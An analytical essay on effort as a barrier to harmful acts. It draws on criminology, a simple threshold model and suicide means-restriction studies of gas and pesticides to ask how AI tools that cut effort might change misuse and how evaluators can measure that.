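# Effort as a barrier to harm, and what happens to misuse when it falls

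## What an effort barrier is, and why it differs from capability

Many harmful acts are within reach of far more people than commit them. Most adults could steal from a shop, send a threatening letter or scratch a stranger's car, but on most days hardly anyone does. The same is true of far worse acts. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), yet attacks with biological weapons are extremely rare. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans have the means to misuse the genome of a virus. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more in industry. The other applied stricter criteria and estimated 40 to 70. Yet there has been only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters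 of 2001.

Most people do not want to hurt anyone, and fear of prison deters some of those who do. But some people may also fail to commit harmful acts because those acts take time, know-how and effort. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim made this point jokingly when he told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism", and added, "They're busy." An effort barrier prevents the additional harm that would occur if an act became easier while everyone's wishes stayed the same. Its size probably varies a good deal from one kind of harm to another, and it matters more now that AI models make so many tasks easier.

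### Effort cost, friction and capability

The *effort* an act requires is the time, skill, money and trouble a person must put into carrying it out. Time includes waiting, and skill is mostly time spent learning beforehand. Trouble covers everything else, such as filling in a form, travelling across town or asking a shop assistant an awkward question. One part can often replace another, as when money buys other people's skill, so a tool that reduces only one of them may still greatly reduce the total.

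*Friction* is effort that a designer, a seller or a law adds to a task or leaves in place. Some of it is deliberate, such as a delay before a social media post goes public (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023, *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*). Much of it is unplanned. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) argues that physical and technological barriers regulate conduct alongside the law, and separates explicit barriers from latent ones. An unplanned barrier can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, when a new technology makes a hard task easy.

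In *Levels of Friction* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes friction as a scale. It runs from things that happen by default, through things that are legal but annoying and things the police will try to stop, to things that are physically impossible. He warns against people who "turn the scale into a boolean" by asking only whether an act is allowed or possible. His main example is American sports betting, where participation "exploded" once people no longer had to seek it out and could bet from a phone. The example is only suggestive, because heavy advertising arrived together with the convenience and Mowshowitz does not try to separate their effects.

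*Capability* is a yes-or-no question of whether a person, with given help, can complete the act at all. It still depends partly on effort, because "can" usually implies a limit on time or effort. Someone who would need six years to learn a trade cannot do the job this month. If researchers give volunteers a week for a task and the volunteers fail, the researchers have measured only what the volunteers can do in a week. For many harmful acts, though, nearly everyone already has the capability, and only the effort required varies.

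Effort also differs from the threat of punishment, which comes later and only if someone catches the offender. Criminology's standard table of preventive measures, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, has one column for raising the effort of a crime and another for raising its risks. The two overlap in practice, since a slower theft gives bystanders longer to notice. But Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a paper for the British Home Office, argue that the usual offender thinks less about eventual punishment than about immediate rewards and the chance of being stopped on the spot. If they are right, a small obstacle could stop people who would not be deterred by a longer sentence.

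The deadliness of a method is another separate factor. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Know that opportunity makes the thief* summarises a 1988 comparison of Seattle with Vancouver, where handgun rules were stricter. The two cities had similar rates of assault, but the risk of murder was significantly higher in Seattle, mainly because of handguns. In almost any study that counts deaths, a fall after a restriction may mean that the *attempt rate* (how many attempts occur in a population in a given time) fell, or that people made just as many attempts and survived more of them. Only a fall in attempts is evidence that effort held people back.

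### Two questions about an AI model

A *misuse evaluation* tests how much an AI model would help someone do harm. It usually measures *uplift*, the improvement a tool gives a person over what they could do without it. An evaluator might want to know whether the person can now do something that was beyond them, and how much less effort the act takes than before.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that by mid-2025 his company's measurements showed AI models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. This estimate covers whether people complete the task, but not how much time they spend on it.

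For some harms, the only barrier is the time and effort they take. Imagine a fraudster who can already write a convincing letter in a foreign language, given a dictionary and three hours. A model that writes the letter in a minute adds nothing to his capability, so an evaluator who measured only capability would report no uplift. Yet he can now write many more letters, and an acquaintance who would never have sat down with the dictionary might start writing them too. Testing the model alone can't show whether either of them will actually do so.

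In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier writes that skill and ability meant the same thing for most of history, but that computers have already separated them and AI is widening the gap faster. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks some of that was bravado, but hacking of any kind then required real skill. "Script kiddies", by contrast, understood little about computers and ran attack programs that other people had written. As those programs spread, the number of potential attackers grew.

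Schneier's "ability" is roughly capability with the tool in hand, and his "skill" is one part of the effort required. What the script kiddie gained from the program depends on how much time he is assumed to have. If he had only an afternoon, he gained a capability, because he could have done nothing without the program. It may only have saved him time if he had several years, because he could have learned much of what L0pht knew, though he was never going to. An evaluator who records only that he can now carry out the attack will miss how much learning he skipped.

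Schneier argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long process of acquiring the skill also instils a moral code. Amodei attributes the same pattern to selection. The sort of person who could release a plague probably has a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, so ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Neither man offers much evidence beyond the rarity itself, and both mechanisms could easily be at work. On either account, the effort required meant that people who had the skill were less likely to misuse it, and a tool that lets someone skip the training removes that safeguard.

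Olvera is less worried, at least about biology. She argues that people who want to cause harm weigh benefits against drawbacks, and that AI does not yet give them much reason to switch to a biological weapon because it makes more conventional methods easier too. This is a fair reply about which method an attacker picks, but it leaves open whether more people would attempt harm by any method.

### Marginal and committed actors

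A *marginal actor* is someone whose decision to act would change if the effort required changed modestly. A *committed actor* would act at any level of effort in the range under consideration. Both labels depend on that range. Someone who would accept a ten-minute delay may well give up if the task required a year's work.

Criminologists who study the settings of crime expect to find marginal actors almost everywhere. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, holds that everyone has some probability of offending, depending on circumstances, and that even determined or enraged offenders "take some account of the risks and difficulties" they face. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* adds that few preventive measures make a crime impossible. When they work, they do so by changing the decisions of marginal actors, who were already close to not offending. But "some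 account" is a weak claim, compatible with nine in ten offenders giving up or only one in a hundred.

Amodei writes that an unskilled, disturbed loner may lack the patience for a process that takes months, even with an AI model guiding each step. He counts this as part of the best objection to his own fears, but calls it "very flimsy protection", partly because ideologically motivated terrorists will put in the time, as the September 11 hijackers did. He does not spell out a further reason for concern. If the loner's impatience protects the public, a model that shortened the process from months to weeks would weaken that protection, and a test that recorded only success or failure might show no change.

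### How researchers tell whether effort mattered

An experiment would give the clearest evidence, but Felson and Clarke point out that nobody can ethically create new opportunities for burglary to see what happens. Researchers have instead tested minor dishonesty. In the 1920s an American team gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and pocket coins, and only a few children resisted every temptation. Other researchers scattered stamped, addressed letters in the street and found that people were less likely to post the ones with money in them.

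In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign the treatment by lot. This evens out the other differences between the groups, so researchers can tell whether the treatment caused a result, but not how people will behave outside the trial. Transformer reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks with either an AI model or the ordinary internet. Only 5 to 7% of each group finished the three core tasks, and the AI made no significant difference. The organisers had asked everyone to try, so the trial didn't measure how many people would try unasked.

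A *natural experiment* is a change made for other reasons that lets researchers compare people it affected with people it did not. For instance, Britain's gas suppliers made household gas less toxic while cutting costs, and Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that suicides by gas fell along with its toxicity in every age and sex group. Researchers can use this design to see what people do in ordinary life, but they cannot be sure that the groups were alike to begin with or that nothing else changed.

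Two methods help with that. An *interrupted time series* tracks the counts over a long period to show whether the trend shifts at the date of the change. It can distinguish a real break from a decline that was already under way, but not from the effect of another event in the same month. A *difference-in-differences* study subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally. Its main assumption, that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, can't be tested within the study, and its estimate will be badly wrong if the harm moves from one group to the other.

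English car thefts show how badly. From January 1971 new cars in England had steering locks, and older cars did not. The textbook chapter gives figures for thefts and unauthorised takings in London in 1969 and 1973:

| | 1969 | 1973 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cars | 192 | 47 | −145 |
| Older cars | 725 | 871 | +146 |
| All cars | 917 | 918 | +1 |

A naive difference-in-differences calculation treats older cars as the unaffected group and subtracts their change in thefts (+146) from the change for new cars (−145). This gives 291 thefts prevented, more than the number of new cars stolen to begin with. But total thefts had not fallen, apparently because thieves had turned to older cars. This is *displacement*, a shift to another place, target or supplier when someone protects the first. Clarke reports in a 2012 retrospective that in Germany, where the rule covered both old and new cars,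 car theft fell at once and stayed down.

Many studies express their results as an *incidence rate ratio*, the rate after a change divided by the rate before it. A ratio below 1 means that events became less frequent, but it doesn't show why. If the number of new cars on London's roads had stayed constant, the ratio would be about 0.24 for new cars and 1.00 for all cars.

### Why suicide comes into it

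Some of the best evidence on effort comes from suicide prevention, partly because officials record nearly every death, whereas a lot of crime goes unreported. Governments and companies have also changed access to particular methods of suicide at known dates, often for unrelated reasons.

The other part is an argument Clarke and his colleague Pat Mayhew made in the 1980s. People do not decide to end their lives lightly. If removing one method among many lowers the total number of suicides, then obstacles should matter at least as much for crime, where motives are presumably weaker.

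A suicidal crisis and a planned crime may respond to effort differently. A suicidal wish may be overwhelming but brief, so an obstacle that outlasts it may save a life. Someone who wants money by fraud will still want it next week, and can spend the delay looking for another way in or paying someone who has one. Clarke and Mayhew's argument is about how strong a motive is, but how long it lasts matters too. A lasting motive can still be weak, so a tedious chore might permanently deter a thief whom a waiting period might barely affect. Evidence from suicide can therefore show that effort matters even when a person's own life is at stake, but we can't assume the effect is the same size for theft or cybercrime.

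## Why a small change in effort can change how often people act

### The threshold model

Suppose that everyone with a motive for some harmful act has a limit on the effort they would put into it. Call that limit *W* and measure it in hours. A person acts if the act's effort cost, *c*, is below their limit, and otherwise does not bother. Among *N* people with a motive,

attempts = *N* × P(*W* > *c*),

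where P(*W* > *c*) is the share of people whose limit is above the cost.

If the effort required falls from 40 hours to 36, the only people who change their behaviour are those whose limit is between 36 and 40 hours. People with lower limits still don't act, and people with higher limits would have acted anyway. The number of additional people who act therefore depends on how many have limits just below the hours currently required, which may have little to do with how strongly the average person feels.

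In an invented example, the limits of 1,000,000 people follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve and a few people have limits far above everyone else's. The median is 2 hours and the spread, σ, is 1.5, so about two-thirds of the limits lie between 27 minutes and 9 hours. A separate, committed group has a median of 1,000 hours and a σ of 0.5.

| Effort cost | Share of the first group who act | Number who act | Share of the committed group who act |
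|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2.3% | 22,900 | almost 100% |
| 36 hours | 2.7% | 27,000 | almost 100% |
| 20 hours | 6.2% | 62,400 | almost 100% |
| 4 hours | 32% | 322,000 | almost 100% |

Cutting the required effort from 40 hours to 20 increases the number of people in the first group who act 2.7-fold, and cutting it to 4 hours increases it 14-fold. Even a 10% reduction increases the number by 18%. Halving the effort changes almost nothing in the committed group, because almost everyone in it was already willing to spend 40 hours.

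Researchers can't observe these limits directly, and the effect of reducing effort depends heavily on how they are spread. Suppose the first group's median stays at 2 hours but σ falls to 0.5, so that people are more alike. Out of a million people, nobody acts when the task takes 40 hours, two act when it takes 20, and about 83,000 act when it takes 4. Someone who saw the required effort fall from 40 hours to 20 would conclude that effort was irrelevant, and would not expect the large increase at 4 hours.

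The model also counts how many people act, but not how often each person does. A committed actor with 1,000 hours can make 25 attempts if each takes 40 hours, or 50 if each takes 20. Tools that reduce the time per attempt may therefore increase the harm that committed actors do, even if the tools attract no new actors.

People respond to the effort they expect, which may differ from the effort required. Clarke describes car radios that were useless without the owner's code. Thieves couldn't always tell which radios had this feature, so they kept stealing them until a blinking light on the radio showed that it did. The code removed the reward without adding effort, but a hidden obstacle of any kind will probably make attempts fail without discouraging them.

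### Where the limits come from

*Crime and Punishment*, by the economist Gary Becker (1974, first published in 1968), treats crime as an ordinary choice about how to spend time. A person offends if the expected utility, meaning the benefit averaged over the possible outcomes, exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, criminals need not have unusual motives, but they differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker makes the number of offences depend on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and a third variable that covers everything else, such as legal earnings and willingness to break the law. The model has no separate variable for effort, so effort would have to be included in the third.

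It is easy to get a limit out of this theory. Suppose an offence brings in *Y* dollars and carries a probability *p* of a fine of *f* dollars, and that the offender could earn *v* dollars an hour doing something else. If he cares only about the average result, he offends when *Y* − *pf* is greater than *vc*, so his limit is

*W* = (*Y* − *pf*) / *v*.

A fraud that yields $600 and carries a one in ten chance of a $2,000 fine has an expected gain of $400, so it is worth up to 20 hours of work to someone who could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. The limit falls to 10 hours for someone who could earn $40 an hour. Doubling the fine would also reduce the first person's limit to 10 hours. Punishment can substitute for effort in this calculation, so a legislator could in principle make up for a crime becoming easier by raising the penalty.

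Clarke and his colleague Derek Cornish drew on Becker for their "rational choice perspective", but they doubted that offenders are very calculating. Clarke complains that economists mostly ignore rewards with no obvious price, lump very different crimes together, and describe a careful maximiser quite unlike the reckless people who commit much crime. In his account, offenders want money, status, sex or excitement, and their decisions are sometimes rudimentary, made with little time or information. His criticism is a little unfair to Becker, who says that his theory doesn't assume "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation" either.

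Clarke and Cornish separate the decision to get involved in a type of crime, which may take months, from the decision to commit a particular crime, which may take seconds. A locked door affects the decision to commit a particular crime, while the need for a long apprenticeship affects the decision to get involved, as does a tool that makes the apprenticeship unnecessary.

Becker and Clarke also disagree about punishment. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that raising the chance of conviction deters more crime than raising the penalty. In his model, this can be true only if offenders like taking risks. Clarke cites interviews with offenders to support a simpler explanation, that they think little about eventual punishment. If Clarke is right, effort should matter more than Becker's model implies, because offenders face it first.

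### Obstacles that look too small to matter

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009), collected cases in which people gave up something valuable to avoid a minor nuisance. His main example is China's internet censorship, which he easily got around on a short visit. He supposes that the government is content to make forbidden sites slightly inconvenient to reach, because casual browsers won't bother and anyone who does probably distrusts the government already.

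Alexander also gives the example of a shop rebate. A buyer can claim $200 back on an $800 television by filling in a form, and companies count on many buyers never doing so. If the form takes half an hour, Becker's formula implies that anyone whose time is worth less than $400 an hour should send it in. Alexander admits that he knows of no unifying psychological theory that explains why many people don't. He suggests weak willpower, loss aversion, and the difficulty of connecting a dull task now with a reward later as possible reasons.

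Alexander's evidence is thin. He gives no figures for the censorship or the rebates, and fear or a lack of curiosity may also keep Chinese internet users from getting around the censorship. The one experiment he cites found that people at an auction bid twice as much by credit card as in cash, which may have more to do with how it feels to part with banknotes than with the trouble of fetching them. Nearly all his cases also involve people who fail to do something harmless. Small inconveniences might deter a would-be thief just as much, but Alexander doesn't show that they do.

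Still, his claim differs from the plain threshold model in a testable way. In the invented population with a σ of 1.5, a ten-minute form should put off only the 5% of people whose limits are below ten minutes. If a real ten-minute form puts off half of a group who would happily spend hours on the task itself, the first obstacle must deter people more than its length alone can explain.

Mowshowitz builds on Alexander's essay with several principles. One is to look at relative friction as well as absolute friction, because people drift towards the easiest option. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the essay gave music as an example. Napster and its successors made copied files much easier to spread, but almost any song is now free on YouTube or cheap on Spotify, so people no longer need to pirate it. If that is right, making a harmless substitute easier can reduce a harmful act without adding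 any obstacle to the act itself.

Mowshowitz also argues that a change in friction can alter an activity "in kind, not only degree". When applying for a job took an hour, employers could infer from an application that the applicant was fairly interested. AI has made applying so easy in the software industry, he writes, that anyone who applies through a public portal "will get nowhere". Lawsuits might change in a similar way. If filing one cost almost nothing, people who could never have afforded to sue could credibly threaten to, and some would make a habit of it. The threshold model leaves out such changes because it treats the act and its rewards as fixed while the effort required falls.

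Lastly, Mowshowitz expects little to happen at first when antisocial behaviour gets easier, because habits and norms hold people back. He expects these to adjust "slowly, then quickly", and the new norms to become as hard to change as the old ones. He asserts this more than he demonstrates it. The same pattern could arise simply because people take time to hear that the act has become easy. The narrow distribution of limits described above would also produce a long quiet period and then a jump, even if norms didn't change.

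### Impulses that fade

So far the limits have stayed constant, but rage and suicidal wishes can fade quickly. The simplest way to represent this is to let the limit halve over a fixed period, *h*:

*W*(*t*) = *W*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *W*₀ is the limit at the height of the impulse and *t* is the time since then. Now suppose that the person has to wait for a time *D* before starting, and that the waiting takes no work. They will go ahead only if their limit is still above the effort cost when the wait ends, which means that

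*W*₀ > *c* × 2^(*D*/*h*).

A delay thus has the same effect as multiplying the effort cost, and the multiplier doubles with every half-life that passes.

In the first group, 32% of people would attempt the 4-hour task if they could start at once. If the impulse has a half-life of one day, a one-day wait has the same effect as lengthening the task to 8 hours, and 18% go ahead. A three-day wait has the same effect as lengthening it to 32 hours, and only 3.2% go ahead. But if the half-life is a year, as it might be for someone who wants money, 32% still go ahead after a three-day wait.

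A task that requires 40 hours of effort will occupy most people for at least a week, so someone acting on a fading impulse has to be willing to do the work and also stay angry long enough to finish it. A tool that shortens the work lowers both barriers. For such a person, saving time should matter more than the basic threshold model suggests.

The formula assumes that the impulse does not return after it fades and that its half-life is the same for everybody. If the impulse returns every month, the wait may only postpone the act, unless the obstacle is there each time. Interviews about how long people deliberated before a suicide attempt can give some idea of a realistic half-life.

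### Chains of steps

Most serious crimes involve several tasks. In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Cornish compares a crime to a script, with scenes that run from preparation through the main act to its aftermath. An offender may need motive, opportunity, accomplices and equipment before the next scene can begin. A professional car thief, for instance, still has to hide, disguise and sell the car after stealing it.

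If the steps only take time, their hours add up, and a tool's effect depends on which step it shortens. Suppose the 40-hour task consists of steps that take 30, 8 and 2 hours. A tool that removes the 8-hour step reduces the total to 32 hours, and the number of people who act rises by about 40%. If the tool removes the 30-hour step instead, the total falls to 10 hours and more than six times as many people act as before.

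If the task also requires a step that takes 1,000 hours, such as learning a difficult trade, the total rises to 1,040 hours and only about 15 people in the million would attempt it. Shortening the original task by 20 hours raises that number to 16, whereas the same reduction added 39,500 people when there was no other obstacle. Economists would say that the 1,000-hour step *binds*, meaning that while it remains, making the other steps easier has little effect. An AI model that saves its user 20 hours could likewise lead many more people to attempt one harm but hardly change how many attempt another.

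The smaller savings have no visible effect while the long step remains, but they can do harm once it is gone because they affect how many people then act. If someone finds a way around the 1,000-hour step after other tools have cut the remaining work from 40 hours to 4, the number of people who act rises from about 15 to 322,000.

Some steps can't be completed with any amount of work, because they require a willing accomplice or something that nobody will sell. Cornish observes that experienced offenders have alternatives ready for the obstacles they expect, while beginners' plans are poorly worked out. The same lock may therefore stop a beginner but barely delay an experienced offender. Adding obstacles should reduce the number of beginners most, and over time that could also mean fewer experienced offenders, since all of them were once beginners.

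### If people switch to something else

People who find one method blocked often use another, and the threshold model can account for this. Suppose method A takes 20 hours and method B, which works equally well, takes 25. At first, 62,400 people act, all using A. A new law then raises the time A takes to 40 hours. Without method B, 39,500 of them would give up. Because B is available, 46,100 switch to it and 16,300 give up. A researcher who counted only method A would report that the law had stopped all 62,400 people, when it had stopped 16,300.

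A sharp rise in one type of attack after a new tool appears is weak evidence that total harm has risen, because many of the attackers may have switched from another method. If a tool cuts the time method A takes from 40 hours back to 20, attempts by method A rise from zero to 62,400, but three-quarters of the people making them were already doing the same harm by method B.

Whether offenders switch to another crime depends on how good the alternatives are. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the features that make one crime an acceptable replacement for another, such as its risks, its rewards and the skills it needs. An offender who can't find a replacement with similar properties may commit less crime or none. Clarke adds that scruples also limit switching, since most people who would pilfer from their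 employer would never rob an old lady in the street.

Motorcycle thefts in Germany fell by more than 100,000 between 1980 and 1986 as the police began to enforce a helmet law, because a thief who hadn't brought a helmet was now conspicuous. Car thefts rose by only a few thousand over the same period and bicycle thefts fell overall, although either vehicle could have suited a thief who wanted a ride home or some excitement. The law worked partly by raising the risk of being caught, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of effort, but it does show that many offenders did not switch to stealing cars or bicycles.

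Clarke cites Hesseling's *Displacement*, a 1994 review of 55 studies. In 22 of them the researchers found no displacement, and in the other 33 displacement never cancelled the whole benefit. Hesseling expects offenders to switch targets mainly when they already know the other targets or when those targets share the original's features.

These counts probably make displacement look rarer than it is. If offenders scatter across many places and types of crime, the extra offences can't be distinguished from ordinary variation, and Hesseling notes that some authors think the full extent of displacement may be impossible to confirm. Observers can also mistake other crime for displacement. London Underground officials believed that fraudsters had responded to better ticket machines with a new kind of fake coin. Clarke and his colleagues showed that the new coins were turning up at different stations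 from the old ones, which suggested that other people were using them and might have done so even if the machines had not been improved.

Protecting some places sometimes also reduces crime in unprotected places nearby. On the Kirkholt housing estate in England, a scheme improved security in recently burgled homes and removed coin-operated gas and electricity meters from many homes. Burglaries across the whole estate fell from 526 in the year before the scheme to 132 three years later. Clarke thinks burglars were discouraged partly because they could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash. The scheme had several parts, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

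### Determined people and better defences

The threshold argument does not apply to committed actors. How much this matters depends on their share of the harm, which may be far larger than their share of the attempts. If the first group also included 1,000 committed actors, each doing as much harm as 100 of the others, halving the time required from 40 hours to 20 would still multiply casual attempts by 2.7, but total harm would rise by only 32%. In shoplifting, no single offender can do much damage, so the casual majority matters more. In terrorism, the few committed people may matter more, in which case effort matters mainly because it affects how many attempts they can make and how many of those attempts succeed.

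Determined people also adapt. Clarke concedes that when the stakes are high, offenders will test new defences and sometimes find their weak points, and that more resourceful criminals may take over from those who gave up. After New York's subway operator made its token booths bullet-proof, a few attackers turned to more dangerous methods. An obstacle can therefore reduce the number of attempts while making the average attempt more dangerous.

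Easier tools help defenders too. If a program saves attackers 20 hours, but defenders use it to add 20 hours of obstacles, an attack takes as long as it did before. Mowshowitz accepts that AI will help people defend themselves against lawsuits as well as file them, but calls this "a highly incomplete solution" without explaining why in any detail. One likely reason is that defenders also avoid effort. Clarke's catalogue of failed security measures includes residents who propped open the locked doors of their own buildings, and owners of coded car radios who never set a private code, leaving a standard one that thieves knew. An attacker needs to find only one defender who didn't bother. But when a company can install a defence for all its customers by default, even those who make no effort are protected.

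### Ease and publicity

Acts that become easier usually become better known at the same time. A new tool gets news coverage, users show each other what it can do, and someone may advertise it. People who had never thought of the act now think of it. To allow for this, multiply the number of attempts by *A*, the share of people with a motive who have the act in mind at all:

attempts = *N* × *A* × P(*W* > *c*).

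If *A* rises from 10% to 27%, attempts become 2.7 times as frequent. Halving the required effort from 40 hours to 20 would have the same effect, so a researcher can't tell from the total number of attempts which of these happened.

Suicide researchers call the second factor "cognitive availability". *Suicide prevention by limiting access to methods* (2010), a review of theory and practice, distinguishes it from physical access to a method and finds that it depends largely on what the media report. The review concludes that limiting both can prevent suicides where people are unlikely to substitute another method. This is sensible advice for governments, but when a method and its news coverage are restricted at about the same time, it is hard to tell which measure worked.

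Natural experiments that few people noticed give the best evidence on effort alone. Cases with publicity but no change in effort would be just as informative. In three small Welsh communities, householders marked their property and the media covered the scheme heavily. According to Clarke, reported burglaries nearly halved, although marking a television does not make it harder to carry away. Burglars were presumably reacting to the risk of being caught or to the news coverage.

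### What each account predicts

Under all of these accounts, a large enough obstacle will stop most people. The accounts differ on small obstacles, timing, and what happens to the people who give up.

| Account | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated choice (Becker) | An extra hour deters about as much as a fine worth an hour's pay | People abandon large gains over a few minutes' trouble |
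| Situational prevention (Clarke) | Total crime falls, with some switching to similar targets | Other crimes rise by as much as the blocked one falls |
| Trivial inconveniences (Alexander) | The first few minutes of trouble deter far more people than the same minutes added to a long task | Ten minutes matters equally in both cases |
| Shifting norms (Mowshowitz) | Attempts rise late, then fast, and stay high after friction returns | Attempts rise at once and fall back when friction returns |
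| Fading impulse | A wait that requires no work prevents acts for good | The same people act when the wait is over |
| Binding step (Cornish) | Saving time on other steps changes little | Attempts rise although the hardest step is as hard as before |
| Committed actors only | The number of people who act stays the same | Many people stop after a modest obstacle appears |
| Publicity | Attempts follow news coverage, whatever the effort | Attempts change after an alteration that nobody reported |

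More than one of these explanations can apply to the same harm. A single change on a single date will rarely show which ones apply, because a rise in attempts after a new tool appears fits at least four rows of the table. They are much easier to tell apart if someone later puts the obstacle back. Attempts should then fall quickly if effort was holding people back, but slowly or not at all if norms have shifted or everyone has now heard of the act.

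## Suicide methods removed or blocked: gas, pesticides and bridges

*Means restriction* is any measure that makes a method of suicide harder to obtain or less deadly. A fence on a bridge adds effort directly, whereas gas and pesticide policies mostly made attempts less deadly. The deaths those policies prevented are therefore weak evidence about effort but good evidence about *substitution*, which means switching to another method when one is restricted.

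### Household gas in Britain

In 1963 household gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales. By 1975 suppliers had removed the carbon monoxide from the gas, and suicides by this method had almost disappeared. Over the same years the annual number of suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries, according to Clarke and Mayhew's *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988).

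These totals allow a rough estimate of how many people switched methods. Gas accounted for 40% of the 5,714 suicides, or about 2,290 deaths. If nobody had switched and nothing else had changed, about 3,430 suicides would have remained in 1975. The actual figure was about 265 higher, so suicides by other methods seem to have replaced only about 12% of the gas deaths.

Other data are less encouraging. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries. They report that suicides by other methods in England and Wales rose 28% after the British change, which they date from 1958. A 28% rise in the 1963 figure for other methods would be about 960 deaths, or 42% of the deaths from gas. Even if all of those people had switched from gas, other methods would have replaced fewer than half of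 the gas deaths.

Kreitman considered whether something other than the gas could explain the fall. He checked for changes in how officials classified deaths, and argued that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have had such an effect. But he found that suicides by other methods had generally risen, markedly in some groups. In certain age and sex groups the two trends looked "compensatory", which suggests that some people switched methods.

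Clarke and Mayhew conclude that people take their lives when their moral restraints weaken and they have access to a means that is "neither too difficult nor repugnant". The gas figures can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of repugnance. Almost everyone in Britain still had access to other methods, so fear or disgust may have deterred many of the people who did not switch to another method more than the effort did.

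### Did people switch in other countries?

Britain is one of the more favourable cases. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies, summarises the gas results from Lim and colleagues. Suicides by gas fell in all 13 countries for which the reviewers could calculate an incidence rate ratio, with ratios from 0.03 to 0.82. Suicides by other methods rose by 24% to 66% in eight of those countries, fell in two and did not change in three. The rise in Northern Ireland could easily have been due to chance.

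Scotland and the Netherlands both had large rises. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, argue that other forms of suicide were coincidentally increasing there, which masked the benefit of the safer gas. That sounds like special pleading, but it can be checked. The number of people who switch from gas cannot exceed the number who would have used it. If suicides by other methods rose by more than suicides by gas fell, substitution probably wasn't the only cause of the rise. The table uses the rates that Lim and colleagues collected.

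| Place and period | Change in gas suicides per 100,000 people | Change in suicides by other methods per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 1962–1975 | −4.0 | +3.1 |
| Netherlands, 1962–1973 | −1.4 | +3.4 |
| West Germany, 1963–1976 | −2.2 | +4.5 |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | −0.6 | +5.9 |
| Australia, 1960–1970 | −0.8 | +2.5 |
| Japan, 1969–1982 | −0.5 | +3.4 |
| Switzerland, 1954–1965 | −1.9 | −2.2 |

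Complete substitution would explain well under half of the rise in other methods in the Netherlands, and about a tenth of it in Belgium. Clarke and Mayhew therefore look right about the Netherlands, at least in part. Scotland fits their argument less well, because suicides by other methods rose there by about three-quarters as much as gas suicides fell, so substitution could account for the whole rise.

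The check does not show that few people switched methods, because where suicide was already rising fast for other reasons, the totals would look much the same whether everyone switched or nobody did. Lim and colleagues conclude that changes in other methods followed historical trends, not the reduced availability of the poison. That is plausible for most of these countries, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that gas suicides fell.

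### When a new method spreads

A related question is whether the overall suicide rate rises when a method becomes more available. *Suicide epidemics* examined three periods in which suicides by gas increased: 1919 to 1935 and 1975 to 1992 in England and Wales, and 1999 to 2006 in Taiwan. Counting men and women separately gives six groups, and the overall suicide rate rose in five of them.

Among men in England and Wales, suicides by gas rose by 7.4 per 100,000 between 1919 and 1935, while suicides by all other methods fell by 0.9. So at most about an eighth of the additional gas deaths probably replaced suicides by other methods, unless those would otherwise have increased. Between 1975 and 1992, that upper limit was about a quarter. The exception was women in the later period, whose suicides by other methods roughly halved while their gas suicides rose very little.

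These figures are more relevant to a new tool for causing harm than the gas removal is. They suggest that a newly popular method can add deaths and not just attract people who would have died anyway. But the rates alone cannot separate the effects of publicity and access.

### Pesticides: bans and licences

Pesticides account for up to 20% of suicides worldwide, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Several governments have banned the most hazardous products but left others available to farmers.

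Sri Lanka is the clearest case. It banned three pesticides between 2008 and 2011. From 2011 to 2015, the rate of pesticide suicide fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 and the overall suicide rate fell from 18.3 to 14.3, so the rate for other methods hardly changed. The researchers thought that changes in unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and the civil war were unlikely to explain the decline.

Earlier Sri Lankan bans, between 1984 and 1998, coincided with an even larger fall in suicide. The overall rate fell from 52.85 per 100,000 in 1995 to 23.5 in 2005, but the studies of this period cannot show how much of that fall came from the bans. Their figures are also hard to compare. One puts the rate of pesticide suicide at 4.5 in 2009, whereas the study of the later bans starts from 8.5 in 2011, so they presumably counted different things.

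Steeg and colleagues give more weight to a review by Rubbo and colleagues, which they rate as high quality and which includes studies that accounted for existing trends. In the better studies, pesticide suicides fell by 28% to 61% after bans, and all suicides fell by 7% to 45%. The fall in all suicides varied partly because a ban can do little to reduce the total in a country where few suicides involved pesticides.

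The overall suicide rate may not fall even when pesticide suicides do. In India, pesticide suicides fell by 48% between 2001 and 2014, but suicides by another method rose rapidly, and Lim and colleagues think the overall rate was probably unchanged or increasing. They could not date the Indian bans precisely, so it isn't clear how much the bans contributed to either trend.

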